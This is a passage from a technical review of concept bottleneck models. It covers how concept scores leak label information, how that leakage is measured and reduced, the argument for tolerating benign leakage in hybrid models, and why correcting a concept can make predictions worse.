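The last two measures, which come from research on disentanglement (learning representations whose parts each capture one independent factor), barely changed. The OIS differed clearly between the two versions but understated the leak. If the network had recovered every concept from every leaky score, the formula would have given about 75%. The slots are only 0.003 wide, apparently too narrow for a small network to decode most of them. A label predictor might fail too, so the lower figure could be closer to what a model can exploit.

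The scores also detected leakage that arose during training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two identical CBMs on pictures of simple shapes, but gave one of them images whose background colour matched the class 75% of the time. On images without those backgrounds, both models predicted the concepts about equally well, but the model trained with the coloured backgrounds was much worse at predicting the labels. Both its impurity scores were also higher.

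Neither the OIS nor the NIS shows which part of an image the encoder used. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) compared models that differed in how much their concept scores depended on irrelevant regions of the image. Both metrics indicated no impurity in any of the models.

### Estimating mutual information

Mutual information can capture leakage about both the label and other concepts. With hard scores, one can estimate it by counting how often each combination of values occurs. It is hard to estimate for soft scores because counting doesn't work when a score may never take the same value twice.

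One common solution is to sort the scores into bins, but the result then depends on how the bins are chosen. Twenty equal bins between 0 and 1 would group all scores from 0.95 to 1 together and erase the planted leak described above. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that this kind of sensitivity is why the mutual information gap failed their test. The other common solution is to train a classifier on the scores and estimate the information from how well it predicts.

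Parisini and colleagues measure task leakage and inter-concept leakage, each as a gap between the scores and the true concepts. Both gaps are near zero for hard models, as they should be. But measuring concepts one or two at a time can't detect every leak. Suppose a model shifts the "striped" score up or down by 0.1 at random, then shifts the "plain" score in the same direction for class A and the opposite direction for class B. Both gaps are zero, even though the two scores together determine the class.

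*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* avoids this problem by using all the scores at once:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the true concepts are known, and H(Y | Ĉ, C) is what remains when the scores are known too. In the striped example, the first is one bit and the second is zero, so the leakage is one bit. To estimate both, the researchers train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores. For each classifier, they then average −log p over the examples, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct label.

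An imperfect classifier makes the estimate of remaining uncertainty too high. The leakage estimate is the difference between two such estimates, so it can be too high or too low. It can even be negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

The researchers tested the method on artificial data with 30 levels of planted leakage. Some input features determined the true concepts, others leaked into the scores, and both affected the label. The estimates fell as the planted leakage fell in nearly every setting, so the method can rank models by how much they leak. The test did not show that the estimates are the right size.

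The choice of classifier strongly affected the estimates. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the steadiest ones. A small neural network gave erratic estimates on noisy data. Random forests often gave negative estimates, and their estimates hardly changed with the amount of leakage. All the negative estimates came from the smallest datasets, which had 500 examples, 350 of them for training. With 200 concepts, the second classifier had 400 inputs, more than the number of training examples.

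Per-species labels on CUB are as much of a problem for this measure as for surplus accuracy. The true concepts determine the species, so H(Y | C) is zero and the measured leakage must also be zero.

Almudévar and colleagues test whether concept scores reveal attributes deliberately left off the concept list, such as floor colour. Their uncertainty reduction ratio, I(N; Ĉ | C) / H(N), is the share of the uncertainty about a hidden attribute N that the scores Ĉ remove once the true concepts C are known. Calculating it requires annotations of the hidden attributes, which developers usually lack. The OIS may serve as a rough substitute, since it ranked models similarly on five datasets, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.90.

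### Hard scores and the autoregressive encoder

Hard scores and independent training remove most leakage, but models that use them tend to be less accurate than soft, jointly trained ones. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* tries to keep soft scores without the leakage with Monte Carlo dropout. This technique runs a network several times with different units switched off at random and uses the variation between runs to estimate uncertainty.

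*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) attributes the accuracy gap to incomplete concept lists and overly simple encoders. Experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues support the second explanation, since impurity rose and concept accuracy fell as they made the encoder smaller.

An ordinary encoder predicts each concept separately. If a cuckoo's bill is in shadow and could equally well be black or yellow, the encoder gives each colour 50% but can't express that exactly one of them is right. Havasi and colleagues use an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts in sequence, each from the image and the concepts before it:

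p(c₁, …, cₖ | x) = Πⱼ p(cⱼ | x, c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁)

Once this encoder has predicted a black bill, it can rule out a yellow one. The label predictor receives only hard scores. Corrections become more complicated, because changing one concept should also affect the concepts predicted before it. The model therefore samples many possible concept lists and weights them by how well they fit the correction.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that a model with remedies for both causes has label accuracy competitive with that of leaky models and much higher concept accuracy. Kalampalikis and colleagues later compared the autoregressive model with an ordinary CBM. On CUB, its species accuracy was lower (67.0% against 73.8%), but its concept accuracy was higher (94.2% against 80.9%). On CelebA, where the task was to recognise a smile in celebrity photographs from seven facial attributes,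 it was two points more accurate than the ordinary model. Training it took between 3 and 14 times as long. Almudévar and colleagues, who used a different selection of CUB concepts, found a gap of only two points in species accuracy.

### The information penalty in Minimal CBMs

Minimal CBMs keep soft scores but penalize information that the true concept doesn't account for. Their training loss adds a third term to the usual two:

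L_Y(f(ĉ), y) + β · Σⱼ L_C(ĉⱼ, cⱼ) + γ · Σⱼ D_KL( p(ĉⱼ | x) ‖ q(ĉⱼ | cⱼ) )

β and γ weight the concept loss and the new penalty. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares the distribution of a score given the whole image with its distribution given only the true concept. If the two match, the image provides no information about the score beyond what the true concept provides.

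To compute the penalty for a yes-or-no concept, Almudévar and colleagues set a target tⱼ of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. They model both distributions as bell curves with a variance of 1, which reduces the divergence to ½(ĉⱼ − tⱼ)², where ĉⱼ is the centre of the score's distribution. The penalty therefore pulls the scores of all striped pictures towards the same number. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, so a label predictor can gain little from gaps of a few hundredths like those in the striped example.

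The table compares an ordinary CBM with a Minimal CBM under the strongest penalty tested. "Hidden information" is the uncertainty reduction ratio for attributes relevant to the label but missing from the concept list.

| Images | Hidden information, CBM | Hidden information, Minimal | Label accuracy, CBM | Label accuracy, Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
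| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty removed all the hidden information on MPI3D and Shapes3D, whose images show simple objects that vary in a few controlled ways, such as colour and position. On CIFAR-10, which consists of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it removed almost none and lowered accuracy by three points. Concept accuracy fell by at most half a point on the three photographic datasets. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on varied images.

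A weaker penalty on Shapes3D shows why one leakage measure isn't enough. It cut the hidden information from 18.1% to 2.5%, but the model still identified every shape, which it couldn't do from the concepts alone. That percentage measured information about the colours of the floor and walls, while the concept scores still leaked the shape.

### Restricting which concepts a label can use

An ordinary label predictor can use every concept for every label, so a T-shirt prediction may depend on tiny variations in the "shoes" score. In Kalampalikis and colleagues' CREAM models, the developer specifies which concepts each class may depend on, and the network blocks all other links. For example, T-shirts, pullovers and shirts depend only on "tops". The developer can also specify relationships between concepts, such as that an item is either "clothes" or "goods", never both.

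They tested these restrictions separately on Fashion-MNIST with the eight incomplete concepts, where the true concepts give 60% accuracy:

| Restrictions | Label accuracy | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Between concepts only | 90.3% | 30.3 points |
| Between concepts, with exclusive groups | 67.6% | 7.6 points |
| From concepts to labels only | 57.3% | 0 |

Limiting the links from concepts to labels eliminated the surplus, even with soft scores. Forcing the scores in a group of mutually exclusive concepts to sum to 1 also helped, although the results varied considerably between runs. Kalampalikis and colleagues describe their structure as reducing leakage by design, but leakage is still possible. A single "tops" score could take slightly different values for T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, and even a linear predictor could use those differences to separate the three. In this experiment, training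 did not produce enough leakage of this kind to raise accuracy above 60%.

The method requires someone to know which concepts should matter for which labels. Training is faster than for the autoregressive model, taking between 1 and 2.4 times as long as for an ordinary CBM. The restricted model was nearly three points less accurate than the ordinary one on CUB and about one point more accurate on CelebA.

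### Results outside CUB and artificial data

Researchers have tried all three newer approaches on other real data but have seldom measured leakage there. Havasi and colleagues used hospital records from the MIMIC-III database as well as bird photographs. Almudévar and colleagues measured hidden information on CIFAR-10 and on AwA2, a set of animal photographs, and found only the small reductions in the table above. For the autoregressive model, they measured the information in the encoder's scores before rounding, so the results don't show how much reached the label predictor. Kalampalikis and colleagues could show leakage being removed only on Fashion-MNIST with missing concepts, because no model without a side channel had surplus accuracy on their other datasets.

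How much accuracy models lose with these methods depends heavily on how much the concept list leaves out. With eight concepts on Fashion-MNIST, restricting the links reduced accuracy from 91% to 57%. Kalampalikis and colleagues then added three concepts about the season in which people wear each item. With these added, the true concepts determined every label, and the restricted model reached 92.3%, compared with 92.0% for the ordinary CBM. Almudévar and colleagues argue that a loss of accuracy is not a defect if it occurs because the model relies less on information outside its concepts.

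## Incomplete concept sets and the case for tolerating leakage

Most researchers who try to remove leakage accept lower accuracy when concepts are missing, in return for an explanation that people can rely on. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks this gives up too much accuracy. He argues that a model with an incomplete concept list should let through the information those concepts leave out, and that it can do this without becoming harder to understand.

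### What makes a concept set complete

A concept set is complete if it leaves the input almost nothing to add about the label, the condition I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0 that the design of a CBM assumes. The idea comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted to know whether a set of concepts accounts for what a trained network does, since ten concepts can each look important and together still explain very little. Their completeness score compares the accuracy that the concept scores alone allow with the accuracy of the whole network:

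η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_network − A_chance)

To find A_concepts, they train a small network that turns the concept scores back into activations, then run the original network's remaining layers on the result. A score of 1 means the concepts recover all the network's accuracy, and 0 means they do no better than guessing.

Suppose four bird species are equally common, and each has a different combination of wing colour (black or brown) and bill colour (black or yellow). The concept list contains only wing colour. Each wing colour is shared by two species, so a predictor that receives only the true concept can be right at most half the time. More training or a larger network won't help, because the list describes both species identically. The photograph is enough to identify the species, so I(Y; X | C) is one bit. Compared with a network that identifies every bird, the completeness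 score is (50 − 25) / (100 − 25), or one third. If a model with this concept list identifies more than half the birds, it must be using information that the true wing colour doesn't contain.

Leaving a single concept off the list can reduce accuracy to chance. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a label that depends on whether an odd number of independent concepts is present. If one concept is missing, both labels are equally likely whatever the others are, so even a list with 99 of the 100 concepts has a completeness score of 0.

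In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) call a concept set incomplete if H(Y | C) > 0, meaning that the true concepts leave some uncertainty about the label. The two definitions agree when the photograph determines the label but differ when the labels are noisy, for instance because annotators disagree about a blurred bird. Leakage from the photograph could not remove this uncertainty.

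### Hybrid CBMs

The usual way to handle missing concepts is a hybrid CBM, whose label predictor also takes some unnamed activations as input. The concept loss applies only to the named scores, so the unnamed activations can take whatever values reduce the label error. In the bird example, one of them could encode bill colour. The model could then identify all four species while its wing score still represented wing colour.

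This training doesn't prevent an unnamed activation from also encoding the wing colour, or even the species. The label predictor could then ignore the named scores. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure how much a model depends on its unnamed inputs by running it twice, once normally and once with those inputs replaced by values that don't depend on the photograph. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of photographs that get the same label both times.

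Debot and Marra tested several designs on CelebA, where the facial attributes don't determine the label, and on pairs of handwritten digits, where the task was to add the digits and the concepts determined the sum. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even on the digit task. They then added a penalty for disagreement between the two runs. With this penalty, models with a flexible label predictor learned to add the digits accurately without the channel. Models with a linear predictor couldn't be both accurate and independent of the channel, because a weighted sum of the concepts can't express the task. These models needed the channel to supply combinations of concepts, even though no concept was missing.

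Espinosa Zarlenga also had to limit the side channel in one experiment, which used scene photographs from 717 classes with about 20 examples of each. He switched off 75% of the unnamed activations at random during training to stop them from memorising the photographs.

### The argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga starts from the premise that real concept sets are usually incomplete. Annotation is expensive, and developers can't foresee every concept a future task will need. Language models can propose concepts automatically, but he notes that models built this way still perform worse than ordinary networks, even in their inventors' own evaluations. In specialised fields, there may be no general-purpose model that can recognise the relevant concepts.

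The premise is plausible, but an accuracy gap is weak evidence for it. Badly predicted concepts can also cause a gap, and so can a linear label predictor, as the digit sums show. The absence of a gap is also weak evidence against the premise. The knee X-ray models of Koh and colleagues matched the accuracy of an ordinary network, but the joint and sequential models could have done this partly through leakage.

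His next premise is that a useful model must be accurate, even if a less accurate one would be easier to interpret. He calls this a weak assumption and cites two user studies, including one by Nussberger and colleagues (2022) on public attitudes, which found that people value interpretability but put accuracy first. This is evidence of the public's preferences, and a radiologist who has to catch the model's mistakes may have different priorities.

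If the concept list is incomplete, the true concepts by definition lack some of the information needed to predict the label, so an accurate model must get that information from the input by another path. The information can be hidden in the scores for the named concepts or passed through a declared side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga counts both as leakage, so part of his argument for tolerating leakage is an argument for side channels, which many critics of leaky scores could accept. Developers can also sometimes extend the list, as Kalampalikis and colleagues did when they added the seasons to their clothing concepts.

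The last step is the claim that leakage can be benign. Espinosa Zarlenga divides what the model stores for each concept into a part that changes when a user corrects the concept and a residual part that stays the same. In a hybrid CBM, the named score Ĉᵢ is the part that changes, and the unnamed activations are a residual, R, that all the concepts share. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions, which Verghese and colleagues write for hybrid CBMs as follows:

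- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual holds all the information about the label that is in the photograph but not in the true concepts.
- Localisation: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | R, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Each score adds as much information about the label, given everything else the predictor receives, as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. (The subscript −i means "all except i".)

In the bird example, an unnamed activation that holds the bill colour meets both conditions, sufficiency and localisation. It supplies the missing bit, and the wing score still contributes a full bit. If the activation holds the species instead, it still meets sufficiency but not localisation. The wing score then adds no new information, so correcting it may have no effect.

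Taken literally, localisation also excludes some side channels that do exactly what a developer would want. Suppose the odd-or-even example has three concepts, one is missing from the list, and an unnamed activation holds exactly that concept. On the right-hand side of the condition, adding one named concept to the other gives zero bits about the label, because odd and even remain equally likely. On the left-hand side it gives one bit, because the unnamed activation supplies the missing concept. The two sides differ by about as much as they can, even though nobody could build a better model with that list. The condition works best for tasks like the bird example, where each concept contributes a separate piece of the answer.

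A different weakness of sufficiency is that it treats good and bad evidence alike. If the leaves behind a cuckoo help predict its species, they count towards I(Y; X | C) just as the bill does. Espinosa Zarlenga considers worries about such shortcuts legitimate but sets them aside because they affect neural networks in general. In a hybrid CBM, however, the leaves can influence the prediction through a channel that the explanation omits.

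He doesn't claim that the two conditions guarantee useful corrections, because those also depend on the label predictor. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, have since proved that correcting a concept can do serious harm even when the conditions hold almost exactly.

### A leaky and a strict model on CUB

To test whether leakage makes a model less interpretable, Espinosa Zarlenga made an incomplete version of the bird task. The 112 concepts that Koh and colleagues had used fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour and size. He kept seven groups at random, which left 22 concepts. His leaky model was a hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed activations, trained with an extra loss that rewards correct labels once every concept has its true value. His strict model was an independently trained CBM.

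| Measure | Leaky hybrid | Strict CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept ROC-AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |
| Top five weights shared with a strict CBM | 4.31 | 4.45 |

The gap of almost 26 points in label accuracy shows how much a strict model can lose when its concept list is poor. The test was harsh, because a developer limited to 22 concepts would not pick them at random. Some of the strict model's errors come from mispredicting the concepts it has, so the missing ones don't account for the whole gap.

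The concept ROC-AUC is the same AUC as before, written as a percentage. The two models distinguish present from absent concepts about equally well, so the side channel didn't noticeably harm the concept predictions. The named scores could still leak, as accurate scores did in the example with stripes.

The last row compares the label predictors, which compute weighted sums in both models. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. The hybrid and the strict model shared 4.31 on average. Two strict models that differed only in their random seed shared 4.45, and he found no statistically significant difference between these figures. A hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01. The pattern also held for a range of other list lengths. He asks why people who call the strict model interpretable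 shouldn't say the same of the hybrid.

### What the shared weights leave out

The overlap is evidence that the hybrid gives its named concepts a prominent role. The strict model's list cannot include unnamed activations, so on average fewer than one of the hybrid's five largest weights can belong to an unnamed activation. Five inputs drawn at random from the hybrid's 522 would have only about 0.05 inputs in common with the strict model's list, on average.

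But a list of the largest weights doesn't show how much the remaining inputs contribute together. Five concepts with a score of 1 and a weight of 1 add 5 to a species' total. If 500 unnamed activations each have a value of 1 and a weight of 0.02, they add 10, yet none of them appears near the top of the list. The weights of the unnamed activations are also partly arbitrary because these activations have no fixed scale, unlike concept scores, which stay between 0 and 1. A network could double an activation's value and halve its weight without changing any prediction.

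Judging by the accuracy figures, the unnamed activations seem to matter a great deal. The hybrid identifies the right species in 73.31% of the photographs, compared with 47.61% for the strict model. If the hybrid could do no better than the strict model from its named scores alone, removing the unnamed activations would change the predicted species in at least a quarter of the photographs. The share could be smaller if the hybrid's named scores also contain leaked information, but then those scores would no longer measure only the concepts they are named after.

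Debot and Marra call a model *functionally* interpretable if people can follow the rule that turns its inputs into a label, such as a weighted sum. They call it *representation* interpretable to the extent that people can understand what the rule's inputs mean. If a single unnamed activation held the label and a linear predictor copied it, the model would be functionally interpretable, but its explanation would be worthless. In Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid, the shared weights are evidence about the rule, but there is still doubt about whether people can understand its 500 unnamed inputs.

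Debot and Marra compared weights across more of the model, using linear hybrids trained on CelebA to predict whether a person looks young. They examined the ten largest weights and the total weight on named and unnamed inputs. In a model trained only for accuracy, many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed activations. When they penalised reliance on the side channel, concepts such as "gray hair" ranked highest and the concepts' share of the total weight rose. Accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, so the first model had relied on its side channel for almost no gain in accuracy.

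Good results from correcting concepts also don't show that the named concepts account for a model's predictions. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond strongly to corrected concepts while still getting much of its information about the label through the side channel. Running Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid with and without its unnamed activations would be a more direct test.

### Whether the objection can be falsified

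Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the objection to leakage is unfalsifiable without an agreed definition of interpretability. This is a fair criticism of papers that call leaky models "uninterpretable" without defining the term. But a claim can be tested if its definition is stated, even if not everyone agrees on it, and several of his opponents do state one.

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) define interpretability as alignment between the model's concepts and the properties that generated the image. Alignment has two conditions. First, fixing a property must fix the corresponding score, whatever values the other properties take. Second, the score must move in one direction as the property increases. The leaky "striped" score fails the first condition, because it is 0.9 in one class and 0.7 in the other for the same stripes. Marconato and colleagues also consider an explanation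 faithful only if the input affects the class scores through the concepts alone. Their model also has unnamed factors, but it uses them only to reconstruct the image, not to predict the label.

Alignment, as they define it, is hard to measure. They use DCI to estimate it, the disentanglement measure that hardly changed when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues deliberately introduced leakage. Alignment also depends on the user. Their follow-up, *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), requires alignment with the user's own vocabulary of concepts, so a radiologist may be able to interpret a model that her patient cannot.

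Parisini and colleagues call a model interpretable if people can trace each output, uniquely and without randomness, to how active the model's meaningful concepts are. The CUB hybrid would fail this test if it assigned different species to two photographs with the same 22 scores, and anyone with the model could look for such pairs. Parisini and colleagues say that leaky models give only the illusion of interpretability. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts don't cover, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the grade score. A doctor can't properly supervise a recommendation based on hidden information, and if she corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

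Each of the hybrid's 22 named scores could in principle meet the standard of Almudévar and colleagues, who want a score to contain only information about its own concept. The model as a whole would not, because they count any information in its internal representation beyond the concepts as leakage. They also argue that the choice of concepts limits how accurate an interpretable model can be, so a richer architecture can't remove the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

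The definitions of interpretability conflict, and a hybrid model with clean scores for its named concepts could satisfy one definition and fail another. The general claim that leakage reduces interpretability is therefore ambiguous, but each specific version of it can be tested. Espinosa Zarlenga in effect tests one version by comparing concept accuracy, corrections and weights, and finds no loss.

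The result of that test is a problem for some of his opponents. Parisini and colleagues call performance after corrections "the only robust indicator of interpretability" in a CBM, and the hybrid did better than the strict model on that indicator. They can reply that an indicator that works for ordinary CBMs may fail when a model has a side channel, as Debot and Marra's argument suggests. But critics whose only evidence is performance after corrections can't dismiss the result.

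### When a partial explanation misleads

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that partial explanations are useful. Experts, for example, often give only some of their reasons. When concepts are missing, neither a strict model nor a leaky one can fully explain its predictions, so he sees no reason to choose a strict model over a more accurate leaky one.

This conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave its answer. With 22 concepts, neither model's list explains the species. But if the strict model passes only hard scores to its label predictor, its list does explain its answer, because anyone with the 22 values and the weights can recompute it. Recomputing the hybrid's answer also requires the 500 unnamed activations. A birder gets more right answers from the hybrid but can account for only part of each, whereas she can find out exactly where each of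 the strict model's errors came from. Either choice is reasonable, depending on whether she needs the best answer or needs to check it.

Whether the hybrid's explanation misleads her depends largely on what the screen shows. Suppose it shows "brown wings, white belly, therefore Black-billed Cuckoo", but the concepts alone would have led to another species and the unnamed activations changed the result. Each concept may be correct, but the "therefore" is false, and she has no way to notice. If the screen also shows that unnamed activations influenced the answer, the explanation is incomplete but true.

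A general warning of this kind wouldn't tell the birder how far to trust the concept list for the photograph in front of her. Comparing Debot and Marra's two runs could help, because it shows whether the model's answer for that photograph would have been the same without the unnamed activations. If the answers agree, she can give the concept list more weight. If they differ, she knows that the listed concepts don't account for the prediction and that she should look at the bird herself. She still can't ask what the unnamed activations represent, as she could ask a human expert who had given only some of her reasons.

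## When correcting a concept makes the prediction worse

A birder who sees that a cuckoo's bill is black can correct the model's score for that concept. Such interventions are the main way concept-based models are supposed to give people control. Koh and colleagues expected them to be most useful in high-stakes fields such as medicine, and wherever people recognise the concepts more easily than the label. Most people, for example, can tell a black bill from a yellow one without knowing anything about cuckoos.

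Interventions also test whether a model uses its concepts, and false values are as useful for this as true ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that if a model bypasses its concepts, neither should affect its predictions much. In its experiments, models whose internal features were more cleanly divided between the concepts gained more accuracy from true values and lost more from false ones. A sharp drop in accuracy after someone enters false values is therefore a good sign, but a drop after they enter true values means that users don't have the promised control over the model's predictions.

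### Early results

Corrections improved most of the models that Koh and colleagues trained, but not the joint knee model that gave little weight to the concepts, or the joint bird model, which was the most accurate of the three bird models before any correction. In joint and sequential training, the label predictor never receives a list of true concept values, so a corrected list is unlike the inputs it was trained on.

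Corrections also helped less when the knee grade came from a weighted sum of the concepts instead of a small neural network, although the two kinds of model were about equally accurate before any corrections. Koh and colleagues could not explain this, and concluded that label accuracy and concept accuracy are not enough to predict how well a model will respond to corrections.

The corrections to these models were simulated rather than made by a person. For the knee X-rays, the true values were readings that radiologists had recorded earlier, mostly one radiologist per X-ray. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist and a model might do better together than either alone, but say that showing this would take careful studies with people. Later researchers have simulated corrections in the same way.

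Checking every concept would take an expert a long time, so *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares rules for choosing which to correct first. On CUB, halving the error took 43 corrections with concepts chosen at random, but 12 when starting with the scores closest to 0.5, where the encoder was least certain. In the cuckoo example, this rule would send the birder to the bill (0.20) before the belly (0.90) and the wings (0.95). The advantage was smaller when each correction covered a whole group of concepts, such as wing colour. Halving the error then took 7 of the 28 groups instead of 11.

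On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images that experts annotated with concepts, corrections raised the average error of joint and sequential models, whichever rule Shin and colleagues used. They suspect that the concept list is too limited and that the models had relied on leaked information. Even with every concept corrected, the error was around 29% on SkinCon, compared with 0% on CUB. When they hid half the concepts that determined the label in artificial data, about 13% of predictions were still wrong after they corrected all the remaining concepts.

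Some of the harm came from how researchers make corrections. Shin and colleagues selected bird photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting value. The cause was the common practice of setting a concept to 0 when the relevant part of the bird isn't visible, which turns "I can't see the wings" into "the wings are not black". Koh and colleagues had avoided this by correcting only visible concepts.

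The majority vote within each species creates a different problem. Most photographs of Black Terns in CUB show black underparts, but a few show white ones. The vote labels them all black, so the model learns to associate Black Terns with black underparts. A birder who correctly changes the score to "white" for one of the exceptions can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Shin and colleagues warn that a model with race among its concepts could fail in the same way. If most of the physicians in its training data were white, it might recognise an Asian man as a physician only if it misclassified his race.

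### Full and partial harm

Verghese and colleagues define intervention harm as the change in the expected label loss when true values replace a chosen set of concept scores:

η(S) = E[L(f(ĉ_S, r), y)] − E[L(f(ĉ, r), y)]

S is the set of concepts that the user corrects, and ĉ_S is the list of scores after those corrections. r stands for the unnamed activations of a hybrid CBM, which the corrections don't change. L is the label loss, and E is the average over all inputs. Correcting the concepts in S is harmful if η(S) is above zero and safe otherwise.

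This definition averages over inputs, so a correction can be safe on average and still make the prediction worse for some photographs. A correction can also be harmful without changing any predicted label. If it lowers the probability of the right species from 80% to 70%, the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.22 to 0.36, although the model still predicts the right species.

Harm is full if S contains every concept and partial if it leaves some out. Users will rarely check dozens of concepts, so partial corrections matter more in practice, and they can go wrong even when a full correction would help. Suppose a model has separate scores for "black bill" and "yellow bill" and mistakes a black bill for a yellow one. If the user corrects only the first score, the label predictor receives scores for a bill that is both black and yellow, a combination that may never have appeared in training. Leakage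 makes partial corrections riskier. In the striped example, setting only the "striped" score to its true value reduces label accuracy from 100% to 50%.

### The intervention loss

Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to give good predictions after full correction. His intervention loss is the label loss when every concept has its true value:

L_int = L_Y(f(c, r), y)

Training adds this term, multiplied by a weight λ_int, to the usual label and concept losses. This approach resembles independent training, except that the label predictor can also learn to use the unnamed activations.

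He proves that minimising this loss produces sufficiency, the condition that the unnamed activations R hold whatever the concepts lack. The proof assumes that corrections leave R unchanged and that the label predictor is flexible enough to learn the true probabilities. The lowest possible loss is then the uncertainty that remains about the label:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by increasing the second term, the information that R adds to the true concepts.

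The proof doesn't cover localisation, the condition that each concept's contribution stays in its own score. For that, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the hypothesis that neural networks tend to find simple solutions. Once training supplies the true wing colour in the wing score, the simplest solution is to read the colour from that score and use R for the rest.

On the incomplete bird task with 22 concepts, several leaky models responded well to corrections without the intervention loss, including CEMs, a probabilistic variant and hybrids with only a few unnamed activations. Joint CBMs with raw scores, hybrids with 500 unnamed activations and CEMs trained without random corrections gained nothing. Standard CEM training replaces each predicted concept with its true value 25% of the time, which has a similar effect to the intervention loss. When Espinosa Zarlenga added the loss to the three kinds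 of model that had gained nothing, corrections began to improve all of them. After several corrections, the large hybrid was more accurate than an independently trained CBM with all 22 concepts corrected.

The models that gained nothing from corrections on the incomplete task did gain from them when all 112 concepts were available, although the CEM without random corrections improved only slightly. Leakage alone therefore doesn't prevent useful corrections, but it did in these models when concepts were also missing.

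The intervention loss has a limit in ordinary CBMs, because their concept scores contain the leaked information and correcting a score overwrites it. Espinosa Zarlenga used the loss to train joint CBMs on animal photographs with only 9 of the 85 available concepts. These CBMs were more accurate than independently trained ones at first, but their accuracy fell as he began to correct their concepts.

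Another of his experiments shows that a good response to corrections is weak evidence of what the displayed scores mean. He took an ordinary network, assigned 22 of its internal units to the 22 concepts, and trained it with the intervention loss but no concept loss. Its accuracy rose as he set those units to the true concept values. Without corrections, the units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of only 81%, compared with 94% for the hybrid. Espinosa Zarlenga sees this as evidence for localisation, since the units partly aligned with the concepts without being directly trained to. But the result also shows that a label predictor can learn to use true values when someone supplies them, even if the encoder's own scores are a poor guide to the concepts.

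### How a true value can cause a larger error

Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a concept can increase the loss even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. Their counterexample has one named concept and one missing factor. A severity score for knees can illustrate it. A bone spur, the named concept, adds 1 point, and narrowing of the joint, the missing factor, adds 10. Each is present in half the X-rays, independently of the other, so the severity is 0, 1, 10 or 11. The encoder gets the bone spur wrong in 1% of cases.

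The model has one unnamed activation, which is 0 if the narrowing and the model's spur score match (both present or both absent) and 1 if they differ. The label predictor can work out whether there is narrowing by comparing this activation with the spur score.

Now take an X-ray that shows both a spur and narrowing, so that the true severity is 11. The encoder misses the spur, and a radiologist corrects it:

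| | Spur score | Unnamed activation | Narrowing, as inferred | Predicted severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 1 (differs) | present | 10 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 (differs) | absent | 1 |

The activation still encodes a difference from the old, wrong score. When the radiologist corrects that score, the label predictor infers the narrowing incorrectly, and its error grows from 1 point to 10. Over all X-rays, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. Yet the activation supplies 0.92 of the one bit of information that the true spur value leaves undetermined.

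If the encoder is wrong with probability p and narrowing is worth b points, the harm is (b² − 1)p. A smaller p brings sufficiency closer to exact, and a larger b increases the harm. Verghese and colleagues can therefore come as close to exact sufficiency as they like and still make the harm arbitrarily large.

This result depends heavily on the choice of loss. The same 1% of predictions are wrong before and after the correction, so the error rate doesn't change. With any loss that has a maximum value B, the harm in this example can't exceed pB, and it shrinks towards zero as sufficiency becomes exact. Squared error has no maximum, but it grows without limit here only because a larger b stretches the severity scale. Relative to the variance of the severity scores, the harm always stays below 4p, or 4% in the example. On a fixed scale, such as knee grades from 0 to 3, this construction could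 not make the squared error grow without limit.

Cross-entropy can grow without limit even when the set of labels is fixed. Before any correction, comparing the activation with the spur score always gives the right answer about the narrowing, so a well-trained classifier would be almost certain of that answer. After the correction, it would be almost certain of the wrong one. The model would make no more mistakes than before, but it would be far more confident in some of them.

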